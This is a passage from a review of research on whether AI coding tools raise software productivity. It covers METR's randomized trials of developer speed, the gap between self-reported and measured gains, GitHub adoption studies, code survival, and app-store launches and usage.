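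A "task" here is a pull request, and the researchers didn't measure how long the work took. At Microsoft, developers without early access averaged 0.86 pull requests a week before the experiment, so the 27% gain there amounts to about one extra pull request a month. Cui and colleagues argue that the size of a pull request stays fairly stable within one company. If developers had only split the same work into more pull requests, the number of commits would not have risen. Commits rose by 14%, about half as much as pull requests, but the standard error was 10 percentage points, so some splitting remains possible.

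The estimates are noisy partly because many developers with access to the tool didn't use it. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up, and two reminders raised the share to 42.5%. The researchers therefore had to scale up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect on users. Suppose 40% of the people with access use the tool, and their whole group completes 10% more pull requests than the other group. If the tool did nothing for people who didn't use it, its effect on users must have been about 25%. Scaling up also multiplies the noise by 2.5. Of the three companies, only Microsoft had a statistically significant rise in pull requests. A fourth experiment, also at Accenture, was abandoned when the company laid off 42% of the participants. Including a rough estimate from it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

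The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of pull requests, but at Accenture the share of builds that succeeded in turning code into a working program fell by 17%.

### Experienced developers on their own code

METR's trial in early 2025 measured real work in a fixed unit. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) objected in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that a simple web server probably resembles much of the code AI systems were trained on, and that developers can split pull requests into smaller ones. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, describes METR's trial as the first independent randomized trial in the literature it covers.

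The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting anything that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. This order matters because a developer who knew the decision in advance could have defined the task differently. The developers then did the work, took it through review by a colleague and reported their hours, for which METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

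The outcome was the percentage change in time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

An $S$ of −50% means tasks take half as long when developers may use AI. Over 246 tasks, Becker and colleagues estimated $S$ at +19%, meaning tasks took longer with AI allowed, and METR gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39%. The raw average times differ by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The 19% estimate adjusts for that difference.

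The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, that means they forecast 46 minutes, later estimated 48 and actually took about 71. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6 in both conditions, but they misjudged how AI would change those times.

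Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and reviewing and cleaning up its code took about 9% of their time. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and doing the job by hand.

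Developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks that allowed it. A developer who knew that it slowed them down could have ignored it, and the measured effect would have been about zero. Becker and colleagues therefore list overconfidence in AI as one of five likely causes of the slowdown, along with the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, the size of those projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of unwritten knowledge about the code. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of tasks developers already knew well, and several developers said AI was most useful where they knew least.

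Sixteen people is a small sample, the lower end of the interval is close to zero, and the times are self-reported, although recordings can be used to check many of them. The developers may also have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the task's forecast length, but a difference that size could easily be chance (p = 0.16), and developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than those who said theirs hadn't. Becker and colleagues also estimated the effect in several other ways, and all gave a similar slowdown.

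The more serious limit is that the result may not apply to other developers or projects. Becker and colleagues say it doesn't show that AI slows down most developers, and that AI might well speed up work on a new project or an unfamiliar program. The finding that has held up best is that skilled people can use a tool for months and still be wrong about whether it saves them time.

### The late-2025 trial

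METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing as the tools improved. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a more varied set of projects, including smaller and newer ones. They completed more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories, and METR again assigned each task at random.

In the second trial, returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect. The change from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less for returning developers in the second is not a reliable measure of how much the tools improved in half a year, because six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second figure and the confidence intervals for the two figures overlap.

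METR calls these numbers unreliable, mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Those who expect the most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse, so the trial probably lost some of the developers AI helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

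Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join the trial told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take 1.9 hours and three take half an hour. All ten take 20 hours without AI and 14.8 with it, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the three tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the trial would measure a saving of 5%.

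Developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip assigned them to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If developers tend to abandon the long tasks, the remaining tasks without AI are unusually quick, which hides some of the benefit of AI.

Parallel work makes even hours hard to measure. A developer who sets an agent to work and turns to another task has no obvious way to divide the time, and could record two tasks that run side by side for two hours as either four hours of work or two. The early-2025 trial largely predates this way of working. In METR's later analysis of its own staff, the person with the largest estimated time savings ran more than two agents at once on average, so a trial that times one task after another may miss much of the gain.

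METR concludes that the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but its data are only very weak evidence for the size of that increase. The argument about withheld tasks assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up most. They were wrong about its average effect in early 2025, but they may still have ranked the tasks correctly, and a developer is unlikely to mistake which way is faster when the difference is between two hours and 20. The refusals are weaker evidence, because people may well turn down $50 an hour to work without a tool that makes the work more pleasant. After the first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, even though AI had slowed the group down.

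### Whether the time comes back later

A programmer can save an hour today by writing code that takes a colleague two extra hours to work with next month. Borg and colleagues looked for this effect in late 2024 with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java recipe-search program, with or without AI. In the second, other participants extended that code without AI and without knowing who had written it.

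In the first phase, the AI group consisted of volunteers who had said they preferred to work with AI, so the comparison was not randomized. Their median time was 30.7% lower. The researchers randomized the second phase, which had 75 participants. Those who received code written with AI took a median of 136 minutes, and those who received code written without it took 173. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more, so the result does not establish that AI saved time. Automatic scores of code quality were nearly the same, at 8.49 with AI and 8.44 without, on a scale from 1 to 10.

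Finding no clear difference is mildly reassuring, but a sample of this size could reliably detect only a large effect, and one further change to a small program is weak evidence about years of maintenance. The participants also used tools from 2024, before agents that write most of a program were common.

The experiment also shows how a few people can distort an average line count. In the first phase, the AI group added an average of 643 lines per person, about three times the other group's 216. Without four of the 39 AI users, the AI group's average falls to about 186. One of those four added 10,788 lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a styling library.

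In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), participants built websites, either letting an agent write the code or writing most of it themselves. They then answered questions about their own code and extended it. Agents made people more productive but left them with a poorer understanding of what they had built. Neither completion time nor a quality score captures this loss of understanding, which matters when the website breaks and somebody has to find out why.

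### What people report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers and academics. Their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

One of the value questions asked how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many equally skilled copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need as a replacement. The third asked for a fraction of the value, and METR designed it to mirror the question about months, so someone who answered two months should also answer one half. The answers often didn't match. Judging by the medians, a change of wording can raise the reported gain from 40% to 100%.

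METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, because answers about speed probably reflect uplift on new tasks. It gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI makes no difference to the other 90%, the week's output would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI. The academic can truthfully report being almost four times as fast, even though AI has added little more than a website. METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger.

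METR also checked the answers in each response against each other. It gave a response points for oddities, such as speed and value answers that pointed in opposite directions, and removed 10 of the original 359 responses because they had too many points. About a third had none. These checks catch careless answers, but a respondent can be consistent and wrong. Most of the developers in the early-2025 trial expected AI to speed them up and later believed that it had, and they were wrong both times.

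The sample is a bigger problem. METR found its respondents through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and they may have unusually strong views about AI. METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200 each, which may have attracted some with no particular interest in the subject.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They know about the early-2025 trial, and METR's best guess is that this made their answers more accurate. They may also have overreacted to the trial, or AI may help less with the kind of work they do.

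METR checked the largest claims and found no good evidence of a tenfold gain in value. The claims came from seven people who gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because what they described didn't match what it knew of the tools. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. It couldn't judge the remaining two. Seven cases are too few to show how often such claims are wrong.

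The survey also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median answer was 29% of salary for a month. METR puts little weight on this as evidence of a large benefit, because an AI model had estimated the salaries and some respondents offered more than their whole pay. An employee's willingness to pay is also a poor measure of value that goes mostly to the employer.

### Estimates from work records

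METR has also tried to estimate time savings without a trial or a questionnaire, using 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026. The time savings factor is a simple ratio:

$$\text{time savings factor} = \frac{\text{estimated time without AI}}{\text{estimated time with AI}}$$

To measure the time with AI, METR divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. Each window counted once, even if the person typed to several agents. The time without AI is harder to measure because nobody did the tasks that way. One language model summarized each transcript, and a second estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. METR told the second model to ignore failed attempts and time spent setting up agents.

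The time-savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. They are a soft upper bound on the productivity gain, partly because they include Cadillac tasks, which people wouldn't have done without AI. In a small sample from one employee, such tasks made up 47% of the estimated time. The factors also cover only the work that people chose to give to Claude Code, because they come from its transcripts. Somebody who spends four hours a day coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings does 16 + 4 = 20 hours of work in eight, a factor of 2.5.

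The method also has errors. When METR compared the model's estimates with 34 human estimates, the model's were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually too high. Staff who estimated their own savings for a few days always gave lower figures than the method did. If a person spends half an hour reading an agent's code without typing to it, the method doesn't count that as time with AI, which inflates the ratio. In the most extreme case METR examined, two messages produced work that the model estimated would take 785 minutes without AI, a ratio of 196.

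METR also found that, for one employee, the number of lines committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the estimated time the work would have taken without AI. The model's input for those estimates included the code changes, so the two numbers were not independent, and the result is weaker support for counting lines than it appears.

### Why measured and reported gains disagree

Expressing each result as a factor makes the disagreement easier to see. A factor above 1 means faster work or more output with AI.

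| Source | Tools from | What it compares | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 2022 | Time on one set task | 2.3 |
| Cui and colleagues | 2022–2023 | Pull requests per week | 1.26 |
| Borg and colleagues, first phase | Late 2024 | Time on one set task, groups not randomized | 1.4 |
| Becker and colleagues, measured | Early 2025 | Time on developers' own tasks | 0.84 |
| Becker and colleagues, developers' belief afterwards | Early 2025 | The same tasks | 1.25 |
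| METR, returning developers | Late 2025 | Time on developers' own tasks | 1.2 |
| METR, new developers | Late 2025 | Time on developers' own tasks | 1.04 |
| METR, transcripts | January 2026 | Estimated time on work given to Claude Code | 1.5 to 13 |
| METR, survey, speed | Early 2026 | Self-reported | 3 |
| METR, survey, value | Early 2026 | Self-reported | 1.4 to 2 |

Some of the disagreement arises because the sources measure uplift on different tasks. The survey's speed question and the transcripts both tend to reflect uplift on new tasks, meaning those people would choose with AI. Developers in the trials listed their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because they knew they might have it. METR thinks the tasks in its trials lie between those people would choose without AI and those they would choose with it, so the measured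 change would lie between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new ones.

The tools also improved between the trials and the survey, so a larger figure in 2026 may partly reflect a real increase in time saved. The samples differ too. The second trial lost developers who didn't want to work without AI, while a survey about AI probably attracts people who have a lot to say about it. That would make the results differ even if every participant answered accurately.

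None of this explains the early-2025 result, where the measured and self-reported figures came from the same people, for the same tasks in the same months. Their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points. METR knows of no other study that has compared a field experiment with a survey of the same people on the same measure, so there is little basis for a general rule about self-reports. The developers believed their tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI when they took 1.19 times as long, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's median of 3 by 1.5, to get 2, would assume that different people with different tools make the same error, and there is no good reason to expect that.

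In the 2022 trial, by contrast, participants underestimated how much Copilot helped. Those who used it estimated that it had made them 35% more productive, when it had cut their time by more than half. The group without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute video about it, also guessed 35% on average. Using the tool in that trial seems to have taught people very little about how much time it saved. They had done the task only once, so they couldn't compare doing it with and without Copilot.

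Nobody has shown why the developers in 2025 misjudged the effect. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that it doesn't fully answer the question. One plausible explanation is that people judge time by effort. Some of the developers said that working with AI felt easier, and an hour of waiting and checking may feel shorter than an hour of hard thinking. Quentin Anthony, who took part in the trial, compared using a model to pressing a button that has a 1% chance of fixing everything, which he found much more enjoyable than the "grueling alternative". If so, AI made the work easier or more enjoyable, and the developers mistook that for saving time.

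A good trial can show how many hours a defined task takes a certain group of people with certain tools, but not whether the task was worth doing or how much of colleagues' time it took. Rush similarly argues that time is only one aspect of productivity and that no single measure is the right one. Researchers have not settled on one. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in studies of coding assistants, while a typical study used five.

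Good trials are also getting harder to run. As AI improves, participants give up more by working without it, so researchers have to pay them more or accept that the keenest users will stay away. METR has suggested assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers would then have less reason to hold back their best tasks for AI, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Short, intensive experiments with higher pay might keep more of them in. METR would also like to improve its survey by asking respondents what they would accept in return for a month without AI, then taking it away from some of them. Those respondents would at least have a recent month without AI to compare with.

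## From lines of code to software that people use

A trial that times people on a task ends when the task does, so it can't show whether anybody used the result. To find that out, researchers have to follow the work through the later stages, as Demirer and colleagues did with records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant website for hosting software projects. Developers who adopted AI tools did more at every stage, but the increase was about seventeenfold for lines of code and only about 30% for releases.

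### Matching each adopter to a developer from the year before

The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot introduced in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents such as Claude Code, available since early 2025, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Background agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, followed a few months later. They work on a task alone and return a pull request.

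The researchers estimated when each developer adopted an AI tool by using internal Microsoft records of Copilot use and the traces that other tools leave in public code. For example, Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of a conversation, so they took a developer's first change to such a file as the date of adoption.

Developers tend to pick up a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who was active at the same point in the previous year, had made a similar number of commits in the 11 weeks before, and never visibly adopted any of the tools. They chose developers from the previous year because many of this year's apparent non-adopters may use AI privately, which would make its measured effect too small.

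They then divided each person's weekly counts by that person's own average before adoption and compared the two members of each pair. The figures below cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting is over. The column for background agents has no comparison group because it counts only the agents' own contributions, which were zero before adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Background agents | All three together |
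|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files touched | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | 1.3 times |

Background agents can't publish a release themselves. If their code leads a developer to publish one, the release counts in the column for interactive agents.

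The last column adds separate estimates. For lines, it is 1 + 2.28 + 7.41 + 6.58, or about 17.3, but nobody observed a developer writing 17.3 times as many lines. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022, while the agent figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025. Many of the second group probably had autocomplete already, in which case multiplying the two effects would make more sense. That would give 49 times as many lines, but would raise releases only from 1.31 times to 1.33.

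The gain in releases also differs by product. Developers who adopted Claude Code published 29% more releases. Those who adopted Copilot's interactive agent or Codex published about as many as before, although their own commits rose by 43% and 94%, respectively. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether these differences come from the products or from the people who chose them.

### How far the checks go

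In the 11 weeks before adoption, adopters and their matches followed the same trend at every stage, so the adopters were not already increasing their output faster. The timing of later changes also suggests that AI caused much of the extra activity. Among developers who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits settled and then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. A busy spell at the time of adoption would not explain a rise months later. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the period, showed no such rise.

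The researchers also compared their autocomplete results with those of the three company experiments by Cui and colleagues, which two of them had helped run, and judged them consistent. The two sets of estimates agree less closely than that suggests. The experiments found 26% more pull requests and 14% more commits, while the matched comparison found 11% more pull requests and 36% more commits. The margins of error are wide enough to explain the gap in pull requests, but hardly the gap in commits.

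As a further check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools that contain no AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, made 14% more commits in the long run, which could easily be chance. Developers who started using Docker, a program that packages software with everything it needs to run, made 23% more. Docker may itself help people work faster, so they treat the 23% as an upper limit on how much a busy spell could inflate their results. Subtracting it from the 109% for interactive agents still leaves a gain of about 86%.

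The comparison is much less reassuring for autocomplete. Docker adopters changed 183% more lines and 68% more files, opened 22% more pull requests and published 12% more releases. The last three figures are higher than those for autocomplete, even though Docker doesn't write code. Even the 20% rise in releases for interactive agents is not clearly larger than Docker's 12%, given the margins of error. Docker might be an unfair comparison for releases, since packaging software is often part of releasing it, but the data don't rule out that agents added only a few percent to releases.

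No matching method can fully correct for the fact that adopters chose to adopt. Someone who starts using Claude Code because they just thought of a project that suits it might have written a lot of code anyway, while their match from the previous year had no such project.

### What the elasticity of 0.25 rests on

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the weak-link argument that extra code is of little use without more human work. They estimated the elasticity from the autocomplete column alone. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so they could treat its effect as a single initial increase in lines and find the CES function that, repeated at each of the five later steps, best reproduces the other figures. The best fit has an elasticity of 0.25 and gives the previous stage's output a weight of 0.75. Starting from 228% more lines, it predicts 55% more files, 30% more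 commits, 19% more pull requests, 13% more repositories and 9% more releases, all fairly close to the observed figures. The researchers call the function highly stylized and the evidence suggestive.

The low elasticity depends heavily on the first step, from lines to files, where most of the gain disappears. Padding also distorts line counts more than the other counts. If we leave lines out and start from the 51% rise in files, an elasticity of 1 fits the remaining stages as well as 0.25 does.

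| Stage | Observed | Elasticity 0.25, weight 0.75 | Elasticity 1, weight 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +29% | +31% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +18% | +19% |
| Repositories | +14% | +13% | +12% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +8% |

With the fitted elasticity of 0.25, even an unlimited amount of code would raise releases by only about 9%, while with an elasticity of 1 there is no limit to the increase.

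The fitted function also describes the Docker adopters fairly well. Given their 183% rise in lines, it predicts 52% more files and 9% more releases, compared with the observed 68% and 12%. The pattern may therefore be partly due to how these counts change whenever developers get busier, with or without AI.

The function can't explain the results for interactive agents if the agents only write lines of code. Under the fitted values, more code alone can raise the number of files by at most 59%, but these agents raised it by 187%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help directly with later stages, which is plausible, since an agent can edit many files and draft the description of a commit. A higher elasticity would also explain the result. Kwa argued on other grounds that the elasticity must be at least 0.5, and these figures don't rule that out.

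### Is most of the extra code useless?

The gap between 17 times the code and 1.3 times the releases may partly reflect how the researchers counted releases, rather than wasted code. For each developer and week, they took the repositories to which the developer had committed code in the last 12 weeks and counted how many published at least one release that week. A project that publishes on the first Monday of every month would get the same count even if each release had four times as many features. In a project with 50 contributors, one person's new tool is unlikely to change the release schedule. The count can also overstate progress if agents make publishing so easy that a team puts out many tiny releases.

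The figures for lines and releases also cover different groups of people. A percentage change can't be calculated from zero, so the researchers dropped anyone who had no release in the weeks before adoption from the releases figure. Of the Claude Code adopters, 17,180 contribute to the figure for lines and only 2,800 to the figure for releases. The releases figure therefore excludes a hobbyist who published a first program with an agent's help, even though that is the kind of gain one would hope to find.

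The averages can also mislead because they give every developer's percentage the same weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined total rises only 11%, from 101 commits to 112. The distortion is extreme for lines of code. For each count, Demirer and colleagues split the adopters into tenths by how much they had done before and estimated the effect of interactive agents in each tenth.

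| Activity before adoption | Lines | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | +13,109% | +1,285% | +262% | +59% |
| Fifth tenth | +220% | +91% | +86% | +35% |
| Ninth tenth | +14% | +25% | +26% | +10% |
| Highest tenth | −3% | +12% | +9% | −1% |

The large average increase in lines of code comes mainly from people who had been writing very little. In the second-busiest tenth of developers, lines rose by 14% and releases by 10%, and in the busiest tenth neither rose. The researchers ranked developers separately for each count, so the busiest tenth by lines is not the same group as the busiest tenth by releases. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that busy professionals produce large amounts of code that nobody releases. It also suggests that the average gains may not apply to a team of full-time programmers.

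Developers also didn't type all these lines themselves. Before they adopted agents, developers in this group changed an average of about 26,000 lines a week, while the median was between 1,000 and 1,600. No one types 26,000 lines a week, so the average must include material such as copied libraries and files generated by other programs. The count also adds deletions to insertions, so the code Bill Atkinson deleted would have increased his total for the week.

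Demirer and colleagues accept that wordy AI code may inflate counts of lines and files. They argue that it can't inflate commits, pull requests or releases, and that splitting work into smaller commits would make the later gains look larger, which would understate the shrinkage they found. Lines per commit did not fall after adoption. This is a fair defence of the claim that gains shrink between writing code and releasing software, but the shrinkage doesn't measure waste. In their model, the extra code may be good and still be of little use until somebody reviews it and decides what to build from it.

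### What happens to code after the merge

If agents' code were mostly useless, other developers might replace it quickly. GitClear, which publishes industry reports on code, examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that developers were reverting or rewriting a growing share of lines within two weeks. The rise coincided with the spread of AI assistants, but the figures cover all code, so they can't show whether AI wrote the replaced lines.

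Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed individual lines instead. They tracked 648,959 lines added by 2,794 merged pull requests, some by agents and some by people, in 215 open-source projects until somebody changed the lines or 2025 ended. Their main measure is a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which developers change agents' code and people's code. A ratio below 1 means that agents' code lasts longer. They estimated 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.93. When they weighted every line equally, instead of every pull request, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

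The share of new code that developers later change can depend heavily on whether it is weighted by lines or by pull requests, as an invented example shows. Suppose a project has 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and each of the others adds 10 lines that nobody changes. Developers then changed 91% of the new code if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does.

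Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines last longer than lines written by any agent they studied, while Xia and Miller found that human and agent code last about equally long but that agents' code has more bug fixes. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much of such disagreement comes from the method. They ran 88 versions of the analysis on their own data, varying choices such as how to follow a line when its file moves and whether to treat lines from the same project as independent.

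For agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, the result was fairly stable, and developers almost never appeared to change the agents' code sooner than human code. For Devin, an agent sold as an autonomous software engineer, the result depended on how the analysis was done. In comparisons across projects, developers appeared to change Devin's code sooner in 15 of 22 versions of the analysis when every line was treated as independent, but in only 3 when the analysis accounted for the way a single commit often changes many lines in one project. The team also reran the designs of five published studies on the same data, and in each case changing one choice was enough to change the result.

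This makes it unlikely that open-source projects accept agents' code and then throw it away within weeks. But the evidence covers only code that had already passed review, and the labels identifying agents' work are imperfect. Rahman and colleagues inspected a sample of 325 pull requests attributed to agents and found that the agent had done all the substantial work in 67% of them, while people had contributed to or done the work in another 28%.

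How long code survives unchanged is not a very good proxy for its value either. Developers change code to extend features people like as well as to repair it, and code for an unused feature can survive because nobody bothers to edit it.

Code that survives can also make the code around it harder to maintain. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) tracked open-source projects before and after their first pull request from an agent, and compared them with similar projects that had none. In 401 projects with no earlier sign of AI tools, commits rose by 36% and added lines by 77%. In 117 projects that already used AI-equipped code editors, commits rose by only 3%, although with so few projects the true effect could be anywhere from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. The difference between the two groups fits the earlier point about baselines.

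Code complexity, an automatic score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by nearly a fifth, though in the second group this could be chance. If these figures are right, the second group ended up with code that was harder to follow, without a clear increase in output. However, complexity in that group was already above the expected level two months before the projects started using agents, so something else probably contributed to the rise.

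An earlier study by Hao He and others, *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, found much the same for projects that adopted Cursor, the code editor most participants used in METR's first trial. According to the summary in *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), development sped up at first, but the complexity remained. A count of commits in the first months would show the speedup but not the lasting complexity.

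Some of that burden seems to fall on reviewers. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) studied 11,097 GitHub repositories and found that review became about 5% deeper after projects adopted agents, while the number of human contributors did not change significantly. Newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points. That could matter in a few years, when projects need people who know the code well enough to take it over.

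### More apps, but no more use

App stores can show whether new software finds users. Demirer and colleagues collected regular snapshots of the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store and the Chrome Web Store, which distributes browser extensions, along with data from SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. They needed snapshots because stores remove apps, so a list of today's apps would undercount earlier launches.

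| Marketplace | New products per month before the change | New products per month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 |
| Google Play Store | About 42,000 (January 2025), after years of decline | About 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 |
| SourceForge | Up to a few hundred | No acceleration |

The increase on Chrome began in 2024, before agents were widely used. Demirer and colleagues suggest that extensions are simple enough for older tools to have helped.

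Demirer and colleagues measured use by adding up the downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months on Android and Chrome. Apple doesn't publish downloads, so they counted ratings there instead. The totals for 2025 were roughly the same as those for 2024 on Apple and Android, while on Chrome they continued an earlier decline. They summarize this as "no increase in total usage" across four marketplaces, but they show usage for only these three.

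Meanwhile, a larger share of new apps and browser extensions had almost no users. The share of Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31%. The rise was smaller on Android.

Demirer and colleagues give two possible explanations and say their data can't show which is right. The extra apps may be worse, because AI has made it easy to publish an app but not to test it, polish it and find out what people want. Or the apps may be as good as ever but people haven't found them, since store rankings and users' attention don't expand when the number of apps doubles. If discovery is slow, some of the 2025 apps should gain users over the following years, whereas if the apps are worse, most of them won't. It is too early to check, because there is barely a year of data on apps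 from the agent period.

The researchers go further and argue that the figures rule out the main ways the new apps could have benefited consumers. That seems too strong, because the number of successful apps can rise even when a larger share fail. For example, if Apple's store went from 40,000 new apps a month, of which 21% reach 10 ratings, to 100,000, of which 14% do, the number reaching 10 ratings would rise from 8,400 to 14,000. If total use stayed the same, people would be spreading it over more apps, and some of them might have found one that suits them better.

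Download totals are also poor at detecting niche apps, because a few hits can dominate them. A month's new Android apps together attract downloads on the order of hundreds of millions. Ten thousand additional apps with 500 users each would add 5 million, an increase that would be hard to see on a chart. The flat totals are good evidence that AI has not yet produced a wave of hits, but much weaker evidence about whether it has produced more small, useful programs.

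Downloads and ratings are imperfect measures of value. A game that somebody tries once and deletes counts as one download, the same as a medication reminder that somebody opens every day. An app for the 60 members of a rowing club may do its job perfectly and still fall short of Android's threshold of 100 downloads. Downloads are close to the objective for a company that makes its money from advertising in a mass-market app, but the number of members who stop missing practice would be a better measure for the rowing club.

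### Software that never reaches a store

Companies write a great deal of software for their own use, and none of it appears in these figures. Demirer and colleagues list the omission of enterprise and internal software among the main limits of their study. Even on GitHub, they could see only public code. Internal data for November 2025 showed that their method identified about 24% of the people who used background agents, and that about 73% of the identified users' activity was public.

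Malo and colleagues look for signs that organizations now build tools they would once have bought. They cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses, in which 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The answers are self-reported, and no one checked how much money was involved or whether the tools worked. Malo and colleagues also report that purchased software gained share in US investment and that installations of the commercial products they tracked grew, so any shift away from buying is too small to show up in the totals.

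If the shift comes, some of the usual measures will mislead. A firm that replaces a $30,000 subscription with a tool it built and maintains for $10,000 is $20,000 better off, but the vendor's revenue falls by $30,000, nobody downloads anything, and there may be no release. The firm might also have underestimated what its tool costs. Malo and colleagues list what a proper comparison has to include, such as the costs of checking the tool, moving data into it, hosting it and repairing it, and the expected cost of a failure. AI has clearly made the first version cheaper to write, but how much it has reduced the other costs is unclear.

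Malo and colleagues propose testing this directly, though they haven't done so. A customer would choose one workflow and set a standard for an acceptable tool before an agent starts building it. The customer would then record all the costs over a fixed period, including staff time, and compare them with the price of buying a tool. This would measure value to the customer without using lines of code, releases or downloads as a stand-in.

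## Pull requests and token spending inside companies

Companies keep most of their software private, so the best evidence about it comes from companies that give researchers their internal records. Three studies from 2026 use such records from Microsoft, JetBrains and an unnamed mid-sized software company. The records show directly who used AI, when and how heavily. Developers at Microsoft and the unnamed company merged more pull requests after they started using AI tools. At JetBrains, an engineer's weekly token use was a poor predictor of how much the engineer committed.

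### A target to double output

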